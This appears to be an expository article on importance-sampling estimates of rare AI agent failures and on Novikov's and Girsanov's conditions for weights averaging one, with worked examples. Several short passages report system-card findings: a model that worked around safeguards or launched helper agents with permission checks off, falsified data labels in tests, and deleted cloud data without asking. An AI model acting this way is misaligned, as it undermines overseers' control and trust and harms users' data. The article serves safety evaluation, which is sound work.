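# Does Novikov's condition protect importance-sampled estimates of rare AI agent failures from lost probability mass?

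## Estimating rare agent failures by reweighting logged runs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a shell command or calling an outside service, reads the response, and acts again until it stops. Because the model's output is partly random, the same agent can behave well on the same task ten thousand times and then delete a database. Evaluators can estimate how often such failures happen by running the agent many times. They can also use importance sampling, which means generating runs from an altered agent or mix of prompts that makes failures common, then weighting each run by its probability under the original setup divided by its probability under the altered one.

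The correction gives the right answer only if no failure probability is lost. For random processes that move continuously in time, Novikov's condition provides this sort of guarantee. It is sufficient for a certain exponential built from the process to have an expected value of exactly one. The ratio an evaluator attaches to an agent's run is a discrete-time analogue of that exponential, but it isn't obvious whether the guarantee carries over to agents.

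### What it costs to count

Rare failures matter because agents run so often. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) consider a single run that deletes a production database, leaks sensitive data or makes an irreversible payment. They point out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example, in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, yield one harmful answer a day on average.

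The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run the agent N times and divide the number of failures by N. If the true rate μ is small, the relative standard error of the estimate is close to 1/√(Nμ). Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about a million runs, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about a hundred million. Each run takes computing time, and a person or program has to judge whether it failed.

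Most evaluations stop far short of that and see no failures. The chance of a clean record over N runs is (1 − μ)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when μ is about 3/N, so a clean record rules out rates above about 3/N with 95% confidence, but no lower rate. As Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, "zero is not a rate". Their running example is a small open model that they fine-tuned to compare secret tokens safely. It fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically contain no failure, which puts the rate below about 1.5×10⁻³ but doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. To show that it did, they needed a few hundred thousand runs across the original and the fine-tuned model.

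In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind paper on simulated driving and walking, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues observed that being confident a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. A carmaker that could tolerate one at-fault crash in 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to check. After 300,000 episodes of training, one of their simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have had about a 90% chance of showing no falls.

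Testing only one answer per prompt misses even more failures. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with safety training. The model's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Current system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, report measured rates for some failures and only upper bounds for others. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the model redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. An automatic monitor raised 34 flags (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. The standard error on 34 events is about 17%, small enough to distinguish Astra from its predecessor, GPT-5.6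 Sol, which drew 73 flags on the same tasks. Neither model drew a flag at severity 4, the grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks supports only an upper bound of about 5.5×10⁻⁵ on the rate of such actions, assuming the monitor misses none.

The same card covers a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Apollo saw none in 20,000 runs, which again gives a ceiling, of 1.5×10⁻⁴. OpenAI adds a caution of a different kind: a clean result in one test does not establish good behaviour in other settings. True, but a clean result leaves the rate unknown even within its own setting. (A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found it similar to GPT-6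 Astra on most alignment evaluations.)

Monitoring real use provides larger samples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, or launched helper agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. Anthropic could observe this rate only after the model was in use.

### The weight of a run

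Reweighting can estimate such rates from far fewer runs. A *run* τ, also called a trajectory, consists of the prompt x, the agent's actions a₁, a₂, …, and the environment's responses o₁, o₂, … in one evaluation episode. F is the set of runs that count as failures. The *target law* p is the probability distribution over runs whose failure rate the evaluator wants to know, for instance the distribution of runs when customers use the agent. The *sampling law* q, also called the proposal, is the distribution from which the logged runs were drawn. It may differ from p in the prompts, the agent, or both. Yang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and alter the model so that it misbehaves more. Uesato and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and choose harder starting conditions.

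The *importance weight* of a run is its probability under p divided by its probability under q, and the estimate of the failure rate is the average, over all N logged runs, of weight times failure indicator:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}_F(\tau_i), \qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The indicator is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so runs without a failure add nothing to the sum but still count towards N. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p has a weight of one thousandth.

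Nobody can look up the probability of a whole run, but a run happens in steps, and its probability is a product over those steps. With hₜ for the history up to the agent's t-th action, the weight splits into three factors:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\times\;\prod_{t}\frac{p(a_t\mid h_t)}{q(a_t\mid h_t)}\;\times\;\prod_{t}\frac{p(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{q(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}.$$

The prompt ratio is one if both laws use the same prompts. The action ratios come from the two models' output probabilities. Each action is usually a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time, so each action ratio is itself a product of token ratios. Yang and colleagues warn that modest discrepancies per token compound over a long run. For example, a ratio of 0.99 at each of a thousand tokens multiplies to about 4×10⁻⁵, while a ratio of 1.01 multiplies to about 21,000. This compounding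 makes the weight resemble the exponential in Novikov's condition.

The last factor equals one if the environment's response to a given history and action has the same probability distribution in both settings, because the numerator and denominator are then equal at every step. In that case, the evaluator doesn't have to model the environment, which would be infeasible because no one knows the probability that a live server returns a particular page of text.

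The environment ratios cancel only if the environment stays the same, and evaluations often change it. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, a language model made up the tool responses. A second model, asked to pick the genuine run out of each pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI counted flags and did not reweight the runs. Reweighting them with only prompt and action ratios would give the failure rate of an agent that works with simulated tools. Estimating the rate with real tools would also require the environment ratios, which nobody has.

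When only the starting conditions differ, as in the method of Uesato and colleagues, the action factor also cancels and the weight is p(x)/q(x). They show that the best sampling distribution then picks each start in proportion to p(x) times the square root of the agent's chance of failing from there. The square root arises because the evaluator controls only the start. A run from a dangerous start may still end well, and sampling such starts more often brings diminishing returns.

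### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof that reweighting works takes two lines. Average the weighted indicator over everything q can produce, and q cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\,w\,\mathbf{1}_F\,]=\sum_{\tau\in F,\;q(\tau)>0} q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}=\sum_{\tau\in F,\;q(\tau)>0} p(\tau)$$

$$=\;p(F)\;-\;p(\text{failures to which } q \text{ gives probability zero}).$$

If the subtracted term is zero, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true failure rate for every N, and it converges to that rate as N grows. This requires only that q give positive probability to every failure that p can produce. The condition is called *coverage*, and for a failure rate it has to hold only on F.

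Angell and colleagues require q to give positive probability to every output that p can produce, harmful or not. Uesato and colleagues state a weaker condition, which lets q leave out any start from which the agent never fails. The weaker condition is enough. For example, let q be p restricted to failures and rescaled so that its total probability is one. Every run from this q is a failure with weight p(F), so a single run gives the exact answer. This q breaks the stricter condition because it never produces a harmless output, yet Angell and colleagues name it as the optimal proposal. Sampling from it is generally intractable. In practice, meeting the stricter condition is still sensible, because an evaluator seldom knows in advance which runs will fail.

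### A worked example

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers, and failure means deleting customer data. It can do this in two ways. On route A, it opens an old clean-up script (probability 0.01) and then runs it on the live data (0.004), for a combined probability of 4×10⁻⁵. On route B, it decides to rebuild a database (0.02) and does so without a backup (0.003), for a combined probability of 6×10⁻⁵. The failure rate under p is the sum, 10⁻⁴.

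The evaluator builds a more reckless version of the agent without changing the prompt or the servers. This version opens the script with probability 0.4 and then runs it on live data with probability 0.2, so it takes route A 8% of the time. It starts the rebuild with probability 0.4 and then skips the backup with probability 0.3, so it takes route B 12% of the time. If the two versions otherwise behave alike along these routes, the weight of a route A failure is (0.01/0.4) × (0.004/0.2) = 5×10⁻⁴. The weight of a route B failure is (0.02/0.4) × (0.003/0.3), which is also 5×10⁻⁴.

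| Outcome | Probability under p | Probability under q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by route A | 4×10⁻⁵ | 0.08 | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Deletion by route B | 6×10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| No deletion | 0.9999 | 0.80 | about 1.25 on average |

One run in five now fails, and each failure adds 5×10⁻⁴ to the sum, so the average is 0.2 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴, the correct value. Reweighting reduces the variance of a single run's contribution from 10⁻⁴ × 0.9999 ≈ 10⁻⁴ under direct counting to (5×10⁻⁴)² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4×10⁻⁸, a factor of about 2,500. A standard error of 10% of the failure rate therefore takes 400 runs instead of a million.

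This q is good because it makes both routes 2,000 times as likely, so all failures carry equal weight. An evaluator who knew only about the clean-up script would have no particular reason to arrive at such a q.

### Lost mass

Suppose the reckless version never rebuilds databases. Route B then has probability zero under q, so no logged run contains it and the estimate converges to 4×10⁻⁵. Ten times as many runs would only concentrate the estimate more tightly around that value.

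This kind of loss lowers the expected weight. Applying the two-line proof to all runs instead of F shows that the expected weight under q is one minus the probability, under p, of the runs that q cannot produce. This probability is the *lost mass*. In the table it is zero, because 0.2 × 5×10⁻⁴ + 0.8 × 1.249875 = 1. With route B gone, it is at least 6×10⁻⁵.

The lost mass can be much larger than the failure probability that goes missing. The ideal q, which produces only failures, has a lost mass of 0.9999 but misses no failures. The missing failure probability can never exceed the lost mass, so an expected weight of exactly one guarantees that the failure estimate is right on average. But a value close to one guarantees much less than it would in most statistical work, because a lost mass of one ten-thousandth is enough to contain every failure in the example.

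A q can also give route B some probability, but far too little. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. The expected weight is still one, but the runs that would bring the average up almost never appear in a log of practical size.

To rule out mass that is missing even in expectation, an evaluator would like to check a condition that guarantees the expected weight equals one before trusting the weights. In continuous time, Novikov's condition ensures this by making the weight a martingale, a process whose expected future value, given the past, equals its present value. But an agent acts in separate steps and picks each token from a finite list. Is there a condition that rules out lost mass for such an agent, and is it Novikov's?

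## The weight of a run as a stochastic exponential

The resemblance between a run's weight and the exponential in Novikov's condition is easiest to see by following the weight step by step. Assume again that the environment ratios cancel. The running weight L starts at the prompt ratio, L₀ = p(x)/q(x), and each action multiplies it by one more ratio:

$$L_t=L_{t-1}\,r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{p(a_t\mid h_t)}{q(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

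When the run ends, L equals w(τ). A step can be a whole action or a single token. Padding can handle differences in run length. *GIST* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for language models, pads finished token sequences with an end state where they remain under both laws, so every later ratio is one. The form is also common outside AI. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys fields from molecular simulation to climate science that compare two random processes through an initial ratio times a product of one-step ratios.

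### A recursion for the weight

Let ΔMₜ = rₜ − 1. Then

$$L_t=L_{t-1}\,(1+\Delta M_t).$$

ΔMₜ is the proportional change in the weight at step t, like the return on an investment over one period. *Information on trajectories* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a minimal example with two outcomes, which are equally likely under q but have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 under p. The ratio p/q is therefore 4/3 or 2/3, so each step raises or lowers the weight by a third.

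Let M be the running sum of the ΔM's. L is its starting value times the *stochastic exponential* of M, a process that is multiplied at each step by one plus the increment of M. If every increment were 0.01, a hundred steps would multiply L by about 2.70, close to e. With random increments, the sum alone doesn't determine the result. For example, increments of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero but multiply L by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

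How does the weight move on average? Given the history, q picks the next action, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta M_t\mid h_t]=\sum_{a:\,q(a\mid h_t)>0}q(a\mid h_t)\,\frac{p(a\mid h_t)}{q(a\mid h_t)}\;-\;1=-\,p(\text{actions that } q \text{ never takes}\mid h_t).$$

If q covers p at this step, the conditional mean is zero. If not, it is negative by exactly the uncovered probability.

The server agent from the worked example shows both cases. Skipping the backup during a rebuild has probability 0.003 under p and 0.3 under q, so the ratio is 0.01 and ΔM = −0.99. Making the backup gives a ratio of 0.997/0.7 and ΔM ≈ +0.424. The mean of ΔM under q is 0.3 × (−0.99) + 0.7 × 0.424, which is zero. If the altered version instead always makes the backup, the only possible ratio at this step is 0.997, so ΔM is always −0.003 and the expected weight of the run falls accordingly.

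In the example, p and q still share the runs in which the agent makes the backup. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of one such gap when they say it makes the two laws mutually singular, which would mean that they have no runs in common. Weighting still gives the right probability for failures that involve no uncovered action, as *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) proves for experiments that proceed step by step.

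The reverse mismatch, where q takes an action that p never takes, does not bias the average. The ratio for that action is zero, so ΔM is −1. A stochastic exponential whose driver jumps by −1 drops to zero and stays there (Larsson and Ruf, 2017, *Stochastic Exponentials and Logarithms on Stochastic Intervals*), so the run gets zero weight. The other actions have correspondingly larger ratios, which keeps the conditional mean of ΔM at zero.

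With coverage at every step, L is a martingale under q. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) interprets such a product of ratios as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against q. If q is the true law, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays constant. Conversely, according to Balsubramani, every nonnegative martingale with mean one is the running weight between q and some other law. A condition that makes such a process a martingale is therefore also a condition on weights.

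### Brownian motion and quadratic variation

*Brownian motion*, the standard model of continuous random movement, is a continuous path W that starts at zero. Over an interval of length h, it moves by a random amount ΔW, which is independent of everything before and has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance h, written N(0, h). (Plain h is a length of time, while hₜ is still a history.) The typical size of ΔW is √h, so in 0.01 units of time the path moves by about 0.1.

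Movements over small intervals are therefore large relative to the intervals' length, so their squares add up to a positive total even as the intervals shrink. If we divide one unit of time into n intervals of length h = 1/n and add the squared movements, a smooth curve that moves at speed c gives n × (ch)² = c²/n, which vanishes as n grows. Along a Brownian path, each square averages h, so the sum averages one. Its standard deviation is √(2h), or 0.14 for a hundred intervals and 0.014 for ten thousand. In the limit, the sum equals the elapsed time. This limit is the path's *quadratic variation*, the variance it has accumulated so far.

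Suppose the path also has a *drift* θ, a steady push that adds θh to each increment. The extra terms in the sum of squares shrink to zero as the intervals get shorter, so the quadratic variation stays the same. Changing the strength of the noise does change the quadratic variation, so an observer could tell with certainty from a single path which of two noise levels produced it. No weight could therefore turn one law into the other. Goodman (2012) states roughly, in *Change of measure, Girsanov formula*, that reweighting can change the drift of such a process but not its noise.

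### From Gaussian steps to Girsanov's theorem

Let q be the law of Brownian motion and p the law of the same motion with drift θ, and observe both at intervals of length h. The increment ΔW is N(0, h) under q and N(θh, h) under p. The ratio of the two normal densities is

$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-(\Delta W-\theta h)^2/2h\big)}{\exp\!\big(-\Delta W^2/2h\big)}=\exp\!\big(\theta\,\Delta W-\tfrac12\theta^2h\big),$$

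because the ΔW² terms cancel when one expands the square.

The term θΔW raises the weight of paths that move in the direction of the drift. The term −½θ²h keeps the average at one. With θ = 1 and h = 0.01, typical increments of +0.1 and −0.1 give factors of 1.0997 and 0.9003, which average 1.0000. Without the −½θ²h term, the factors would be 1.105 and 0.905, and their average of 1.005 would compound to about 1.65 over a hundred steps.

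Multiply the factors over all the intervals up to time T and let h shrink to zero. The product becomes

$$L_T=\exp\!\Big(\int_0^T\theta_s\,dW_s-\tfrac12\int_0^T\theta_s^2\,ds\Big).$$

Here ∫θdW is the limit of the sums of θΔW, with θ evaluated at the start of each interval. Goodman derives the formula in a similar way, and Zitkovic (2015), in *Girsanov's Theorem*, introduces it with the same Gaussian random walk.

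The recursion survives the passage to the limit. For small h, the factor minus one is

$$\Delta M=\theta\,\Delta W+\tfrac12\theta^2(\Delta W^2-h)+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The bracket has mean zero, and its sum vanishes in the limit because the squared increments add up to the elapsed time. So M becomes ∫θdW, and the weight obeys dL = L θ dW. The quadratic variation of M is ∫θ²ds, and the exponent of L is M minus half of that. The gain and loss of 50% show roughly why. They sum to zero, but their combined factor is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Half the sum of their squares is 0.25, and e^(−0.25) is about 0.78, which is close to 0.75.

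Girsanov's theorem, from 1960, uses the weight to define the law p. Under q, the path W is Brownian motion, and each path is weighted by L_T for a chosen drift θ. If the expected weight is one, the weighted paths form a probability law p, under which W is Brownian motion with drift θ. UCLA's lecture notes *Girsanov's Theorem* (2025) derive the expected weight of one for a finite number of Gaussian steps but assume it in continuous time, where it can fail. Novikov's condition is sufficient to ensure it, as UCLA's *Novikov's Condition* (2025) explains.

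The theorem is useful for rare events. Suppose a run is a Brownian path that has no drift under p and fails if it ends above 4 at time 1. The probability of failure under p is about 3.2×10⁻⁵. Let q add a drift of 4, so that about half the runs fail. In the formula, W is then the path minus this drift, which is Brownian motion under q, and θ = −4. A path that ends exactly at 4 has W₁ = 0 and a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 3.4×10⁻⁴, and paths that end higher have smaller weights. Estimating the failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 450 runs from q, compared with about three million from p.

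Chemists use the formula to reweight simulations of rare events. In *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics*, Moracchini, Pigeon and colleagues (2026) simulate particles that occasionally cross from one stable arrangement to another. To find how the crossing probability changes if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, they reweight the crossings they already have instead of simulating new ones for each set of forces. The weight is an initial density ratio times a product of Gaussian factors like the one above, and computing it takes only the stored noise and the difference in forces along the path. In a test with two particles in a solvent, the reweighted estimates accurately followed the effect of changes of up to 10% in the height of the energy barrier. All paths in that test began from one configuration, so the initial ratio dropped out.

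### A drift that depends on the past

The difference between two agents can change during a run, so a constant drift would model it poorly. The reckless version of the server agent might match the original almost token for token until it finds the old clean-up script, then diverge. Girsanov's theorem allows for this because θ can depend on the path so far. In UCLA's discrete version, the drift at each step can be any function of the earlier increments. The proof is almost the same as for a constant drift, because θ is a fixed number once the history is known, and the factor exp(θΔW − ½θ²h) has mean one given that history, whatever the number is.

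θ may not depend on the next increment, ΔW. If it copied the sign of ΔW, the factor would be exp(|ΔW| − ½h), which for h = 0.01 averages about 1.08 instead of 1. A language model avoids this problem because it computes the probabilities of the next token before it draws one. An evaluator could even switch to a more reckless model halfway through a run, in response to what the agent has done, as long as the choice depends only on the past and the log records the probabilities actually used to draw each token.

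The *KL divergence* of p from q, which is the average of log r under p, can be used to compare the size of the discrepancies in the two settings. For a Gaussian step it is θ × θh − ½θ²h = ½θ²h. The sum of these divergences along a path becomes ½∫θ²ds, the quantity whose exponential appears in Novikov's condition.

| Agent's run | Continuous path |
|---|---|
| Prompt ratio p(x)/q(x) | Ratio of initial densities |
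| Discrepancy between p and q at a step | Drift θ |
| Proportional change ΔMₜ | θ dW |
| Sum of per-step KL divergences | ½∫θ²ds |
| Prompt ratio × product of step ratios | Initial ratio × exp(∫θdW − ½∫θ²ds) |

*Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (Léonard, 2011) shows that the KL divergence between two such path laws is the divergence between their starting laws plus the average of ½∫θ²ds under p. The result assumes that the total divergence is finite and that the starting law, drift and noise determine q uniquely. For text, *GIST* similarly splits the divergence between two models' answers to a prompt into per-token divergences.

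### Tokens are jumps

A more general formula contains both kinds of weight. For a driver X that can move continuously and also jump, *Filtration Reduction and Completeness in Jump-Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the stochastic exponential as

$$\exp\!\big(X^c_t-\tfrac12[X^c]_t\big)\prod_{s\le t}(1+\Delta X_s),$$

where Xᶜ is the continuous part of X, [Xᶜ] is its quadratic variation, and the product runs over the jumps. A Brownian driver has no jumps, which leaves only the exponential. An agent's driver M has no continuous part. It stands still between steps and jumps whenever the agent emits a token or calls a tool, which leaves only the product.

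Most versions of Girsanov's theorem for jumps concern jumps at random times. If events occur at rate λ under q and at rate λ̃ under p, the weight after N events in time t is e^((λ−λ̃)t)(λ̃/λ)^N. The weight changes even between events, because a long gap is more likely under the law with the lower rate. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a theorem of this sort for models that generate discrete data by changing symbols at random times. Léonard's version explicitly requires that the probability of a jump at any single instant be zero. An ordinary language model emits one token at each step, so all of its jumps come at fixed times and Léonard's version does not cover them.

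The jumps can also be large. Every Gaussian factor approaches one as h shrinks, but a token cannot be divided into ever smaller steps, and at the backup step the ratio is either 0.01 or 1.42. Because of these large jumps, a condition on ½∫θ²ds has no unique translation into tokens. For a small Gaussian step, the divergence of p from q, the divergence of q from p, and half the variance of ΔM under q are all about ½θ²h. At the backup step they are 0.34, 1.13 and 0.21. The table uses the divergence of p from q because it gives the right total.

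## Novikov's condition and the mass that escapes without a martingale

When an agent acts in discrete steps, the expected weight falls only at a step where q gives zero probability to an action that p might take. A continuous weight L obeys dL = LθdW, and under q each increment dW has mean zero given the past, so L has no tendency to fall at any instant. Its expected value can still drop below one over a finite time, even if q covers everything p might do, but Novikov's condition rules this out.

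### Why the average can fall but never rise

The loss comes from paths on which L becomes very large. If L starts at one and we freeze it at Sₙ, the first time it reaches n, the frozen weight never exceeds n. This bound is enough to make the frozen weight a martingale, so its expected value is exactly one. L itself is a *local martingale*, meaning that it becomes a martingale when frozen at any one of a sequence of times that grows without limit.

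At time T, the frozen weight equals L_T on paths that have not reached n, and n on paths that have. Its expected value therefore splits into two parts:

$$1=\mathbb{E}_q[L_T\,\mathbf{1}_{S_n>T}]+n\,q(S_n\le T).$$

Every path of L has a finite maximum under q, so the first part rises to E_q[L_T] as n grows. What remains is the lost mass:

$$1-\mathbb{E}_q[L_T]=\lim_{n\to\infty} n\,q(L\text{ reaches } n \text{ by time } T).$$

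The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the expected weight cannot exceed one. It falls short of one if the probability of reaching n shrinks no faster than 1/n. In that case, paths with very large weights contribute a fixed share of the average for every n, but that share vanishes in the limit because no path has an infinite weight. Mijatović and Urusov, in *On the martingale property of certain local martingales*, get the same upper bound from Fatou's lemma, a standard result on limits. They add that L is a true martingale up to time T exactly when its expected value at T is one.

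### Novikov's condition and its proof

Write A_T = ∫₀ᵀθ²ds for the squared discrepancy that a path has accumulated by time T. Girsanov's 1960 paper assumed that A_T stays below some constant, according to Klebaner and Liptser (2011), in *When a stochastic exponential is a true martingale*. Novikov (1972), in *On an identity for stochastic integrals*, replaced the constant with a much weaker requirement:

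$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\frac12 A_T}\big]<\infty\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_q[L_T]=1.$$

The expectation only has to be finite. For the constant drift of 4 from the rare-event example, A₁ = 16 and the expectation is e⁸, or about 2,981, which satisfies the condition. Any bounded θ satisfies it over any finite time. The condition can fail only if θ is unbounded and large values of A_T are too common.

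The proof is easier with a little room to spare. Suppose that E_q[exp((½+ε)A_T)] is finite for some ε > 0, and write M = ∫θdW, so that L = exp(M − ½A). UCLA's notes first localise, freezing everything when |M| reaches n. The frozen weight is bounded and has expected value one. They then show that, for some power k slightly above one, the expected value of Lᵏ stays below a bound that does not depend on n. For any m > 1,

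$$L^k=\exp\!\big(kM-\tfrac12k^2m\,A\big)\cdot\exp\!\big(\tfrac12k(km-1)A\big).$$

Hölder's inequality bounds the mean of a product XY by (E Xᵐ)^{1/m} times (E Yʳ)^{1/r}, where 1/m + 1/r = 1. Here it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L^k]\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{kmM-\frac12k^2m^2A}\big]\Big)^{1/m}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{cA}\big]\Big)^{1-1/m},\qquad c=\frac{km(km-1)}{2(m-1)}.$$

The first expectation equals one because the quantity inside it is the frozen weight for a drift of kmθ. In the second, c approaches m/2 as k approaches one, so c falls below ½+ε if we choose m close enough to one and then k closer still. With ε = 0.1, for example, m = 1.1 and k = 1.005 give c ≈ 0.583, which is below 0.6. The second expectation is then finite by assumption, and since A never decreases, the same bound holds for every n.

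A bound on E[Lᵏ] limits how much of the expected value can come from huge weights. Weights above y contribute at most y^{−(k−1)} E[Lᵏ], which goes to zero as y grows, at the same rate for every n. So no fixed share of the expected value can move to larger and larger weights as n goes to infinity, and the expected value is still one in the limit. With k = 1.005, y has to grow by a factor of 2²⁰⁰ to halve the bound. The theorem concerns only the expected value, not how soon a sample average gets near it.

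Novikov's theorem covers the case ε = 0, where this argument just fails. The original proof was complicated, but Krylov, in *A simple proof of a result of A. Novikov*, gets the result by shrinking the drift. Replace θ with λθ for some λ slightly below one. The accumulated discrepancy becomes λ²A, so a finite E_q[exp(½A)] now leaves room to spare, and the easy version shows that the new weight has expected value one. The new weight is also Lᵏ with k = λ, multiplied by exp(½λ(1−λ)A). Hölder's inequality then gives

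$$1\le\big(\mathbb{E}_q[L_T]\big)^{\lambda}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\frac12A_T}]\big)^{1-\lambda}.$$

As λ rises to one, the second factor approaches one, because it is a finite number raised to a power that approaches zero. So E_q[L_T] is at least one, and since it is also at most one, it equals one.

The constant ½ cannot be lowered. Klebaner and Liptser note that for every ε between 0 and ½, some weight loses mass even though E_q[exp((½−ε)A_T)] is finite. But the condition can be weakened slightly. Novikov (1979), in *On the conditions of the uniform integrability of the continuous nonnegative martingales*, showed that it remains sufficient when C√A is subtracted from ½A in the exponent, for any positive constant C.

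### A weight that averages 0.683

The standard example of lost mass uses the *three-dimensional Bessel process*, which is the distance X from the origin of a Brownian motion in three dimensions. According to *Failure of the Martingale Property* (2010), the example goes back to Johnson and Helms. Start X at 1. It obeys

$$dX=\frac1X\,dt+dW,$$

so a push of strength 1/X drives it away from zero. The push grows without limit near zero, and X never gets there.

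Let this be the sampling law q, and let the target law p be the same motion without the push. The discrepancy is then θ = −1/X, and under p the process X is ordinary Brownian motion started at 1. The weight is L = 1/X, because Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian paths, gives d(1/X) = −X⁻²dW, which is LθdW.

The expected value of 1/X at time T is 2Φ(1/√T) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At T = 1 this is 0.683. The missing 0.317 is the probability that a Brownian motion started at 1 hits zero by time 1. A path can end below zero only by hitting it first, and a path that has hit zero is equally likely to end above or below it. So the probability of a hit is twice the probability of ending below zero, 2 × 0.1587 = 0.317.

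| Time T | Expected weight under q | Lost mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.9999994 | 6×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.920 |

The formula for lost mass from the frozen weight gives the same answer. The weight reaches n when X falls to 1/n. Under q this happens by time 1 with probability (1/n) × 2Φ(1/n − 1), which is about one path in 310 for n = 100 and one in 31,500 for n = 10,000. As n grows, n times this probability approaches 0.317, which is the lost mass.

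Nothing about a sample of these weights would look wrong. At time 1 the mean of L² is about 0.725, so the standard deviation is about 0.51. The average of 10,000 sampled weights would be 0.683, with a standard error of 0.005. UCLA's notes show that every moment of L below the third stays bounded over all time. Bounds at fixed times do not contradict the proof of Novikov's theorem, which also needs a bound for the weight frozen at Sₙ. The mean square of the frozen weight is at least n² × 0.317/n = 0.317n, which grows with n.

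### Where the missing mass goes

The match between 0.317 and a hitting probability is a case of a general formula. Let D be the region that the process inhabits under q and never leaves. In the Bessel example, D is the positive half-line. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_T]=p(\text{the process stays in } D \text{ up to time } T).$$

Bayraktar and Xing (2026) give a short proof in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the martingale property of stochastic exponentials*, although versions of the formula are older. They fill D from inside with smaller regions D₁, D₂, … on which θ is bounded. Girsanov's theorem applies up to the exit from Dₙ, so the expected weight under q, counting paths that have left Dₙ by time T as zero, equals the probability under p of staying in Dₙ until T. As n grows, this expected weight tends to the full expected weight, because paths under q never leave D. The probability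 tends to that of staying in D under p, which may be less than one.

The same argument applies to the weight of any set of paths. For the Bessel process, *1-stable fluctuations in branching Brownian motion at critical temperature I* (2018) states the identity for an arbitrary function of the path and credits it to Imhof. The reweighted estimate of a failure rate therefore converges to the probability, under p, that the process fails *and* has never touched zero.

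The lost mass is 0.317 whichever paths count as failures, but its effect on the estimate depends on where the failures are. Suppose a path fails if it ends above 2 at time 1. The true failure rate under p is 0.1587. Few of those paths have touched zero on the way, so the reweighted estimate converges to 0.1573, an error of less than 1%. If failure instead means ending below ½, the true rate is 0.309, but the estimate converges to 0.058, missing more than four fifths of the failures.

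Swapping the two laws removes the loss. If q is Brownian motion started at 1 and stopped when it reaches zero, and p is the Bessel process, the weight is X itself, whose expected value stays at one. Sampling from the law that allows more paths is safe here, just as it is safe to sample from an altered agent that takes actions the original never takes.

### Ruf's test

The formula assumes that the process stays in D under q. Ruf (2015), in *The martingale property in the context of stochastic differential equations*, gives a test that does not need this assumption. L is a martingale if and only if, for every time t,

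$$p\Big(\int_0^t\theta_s^2\,ds<\infty\Big)=1,$$

where the integral stops if the process leaves its region. Wong and Heyde (2004), in *On the martingale property of stochastic exponentials*, had stated a similar criterion. The test needs a law p even when the expected weight is below one and L_T cannot serve as a probability density. Ruf builds p from the frozen weights, which do average one, by joining up the laws they define. The result can send paths to places that q never reaches. In the Bessel example it is Brownian motion, and the integral of 1/X² becomes infinite as a path arrives at zero, which has probability 0.317 by time 1. Under q the same integral is finite on every path.

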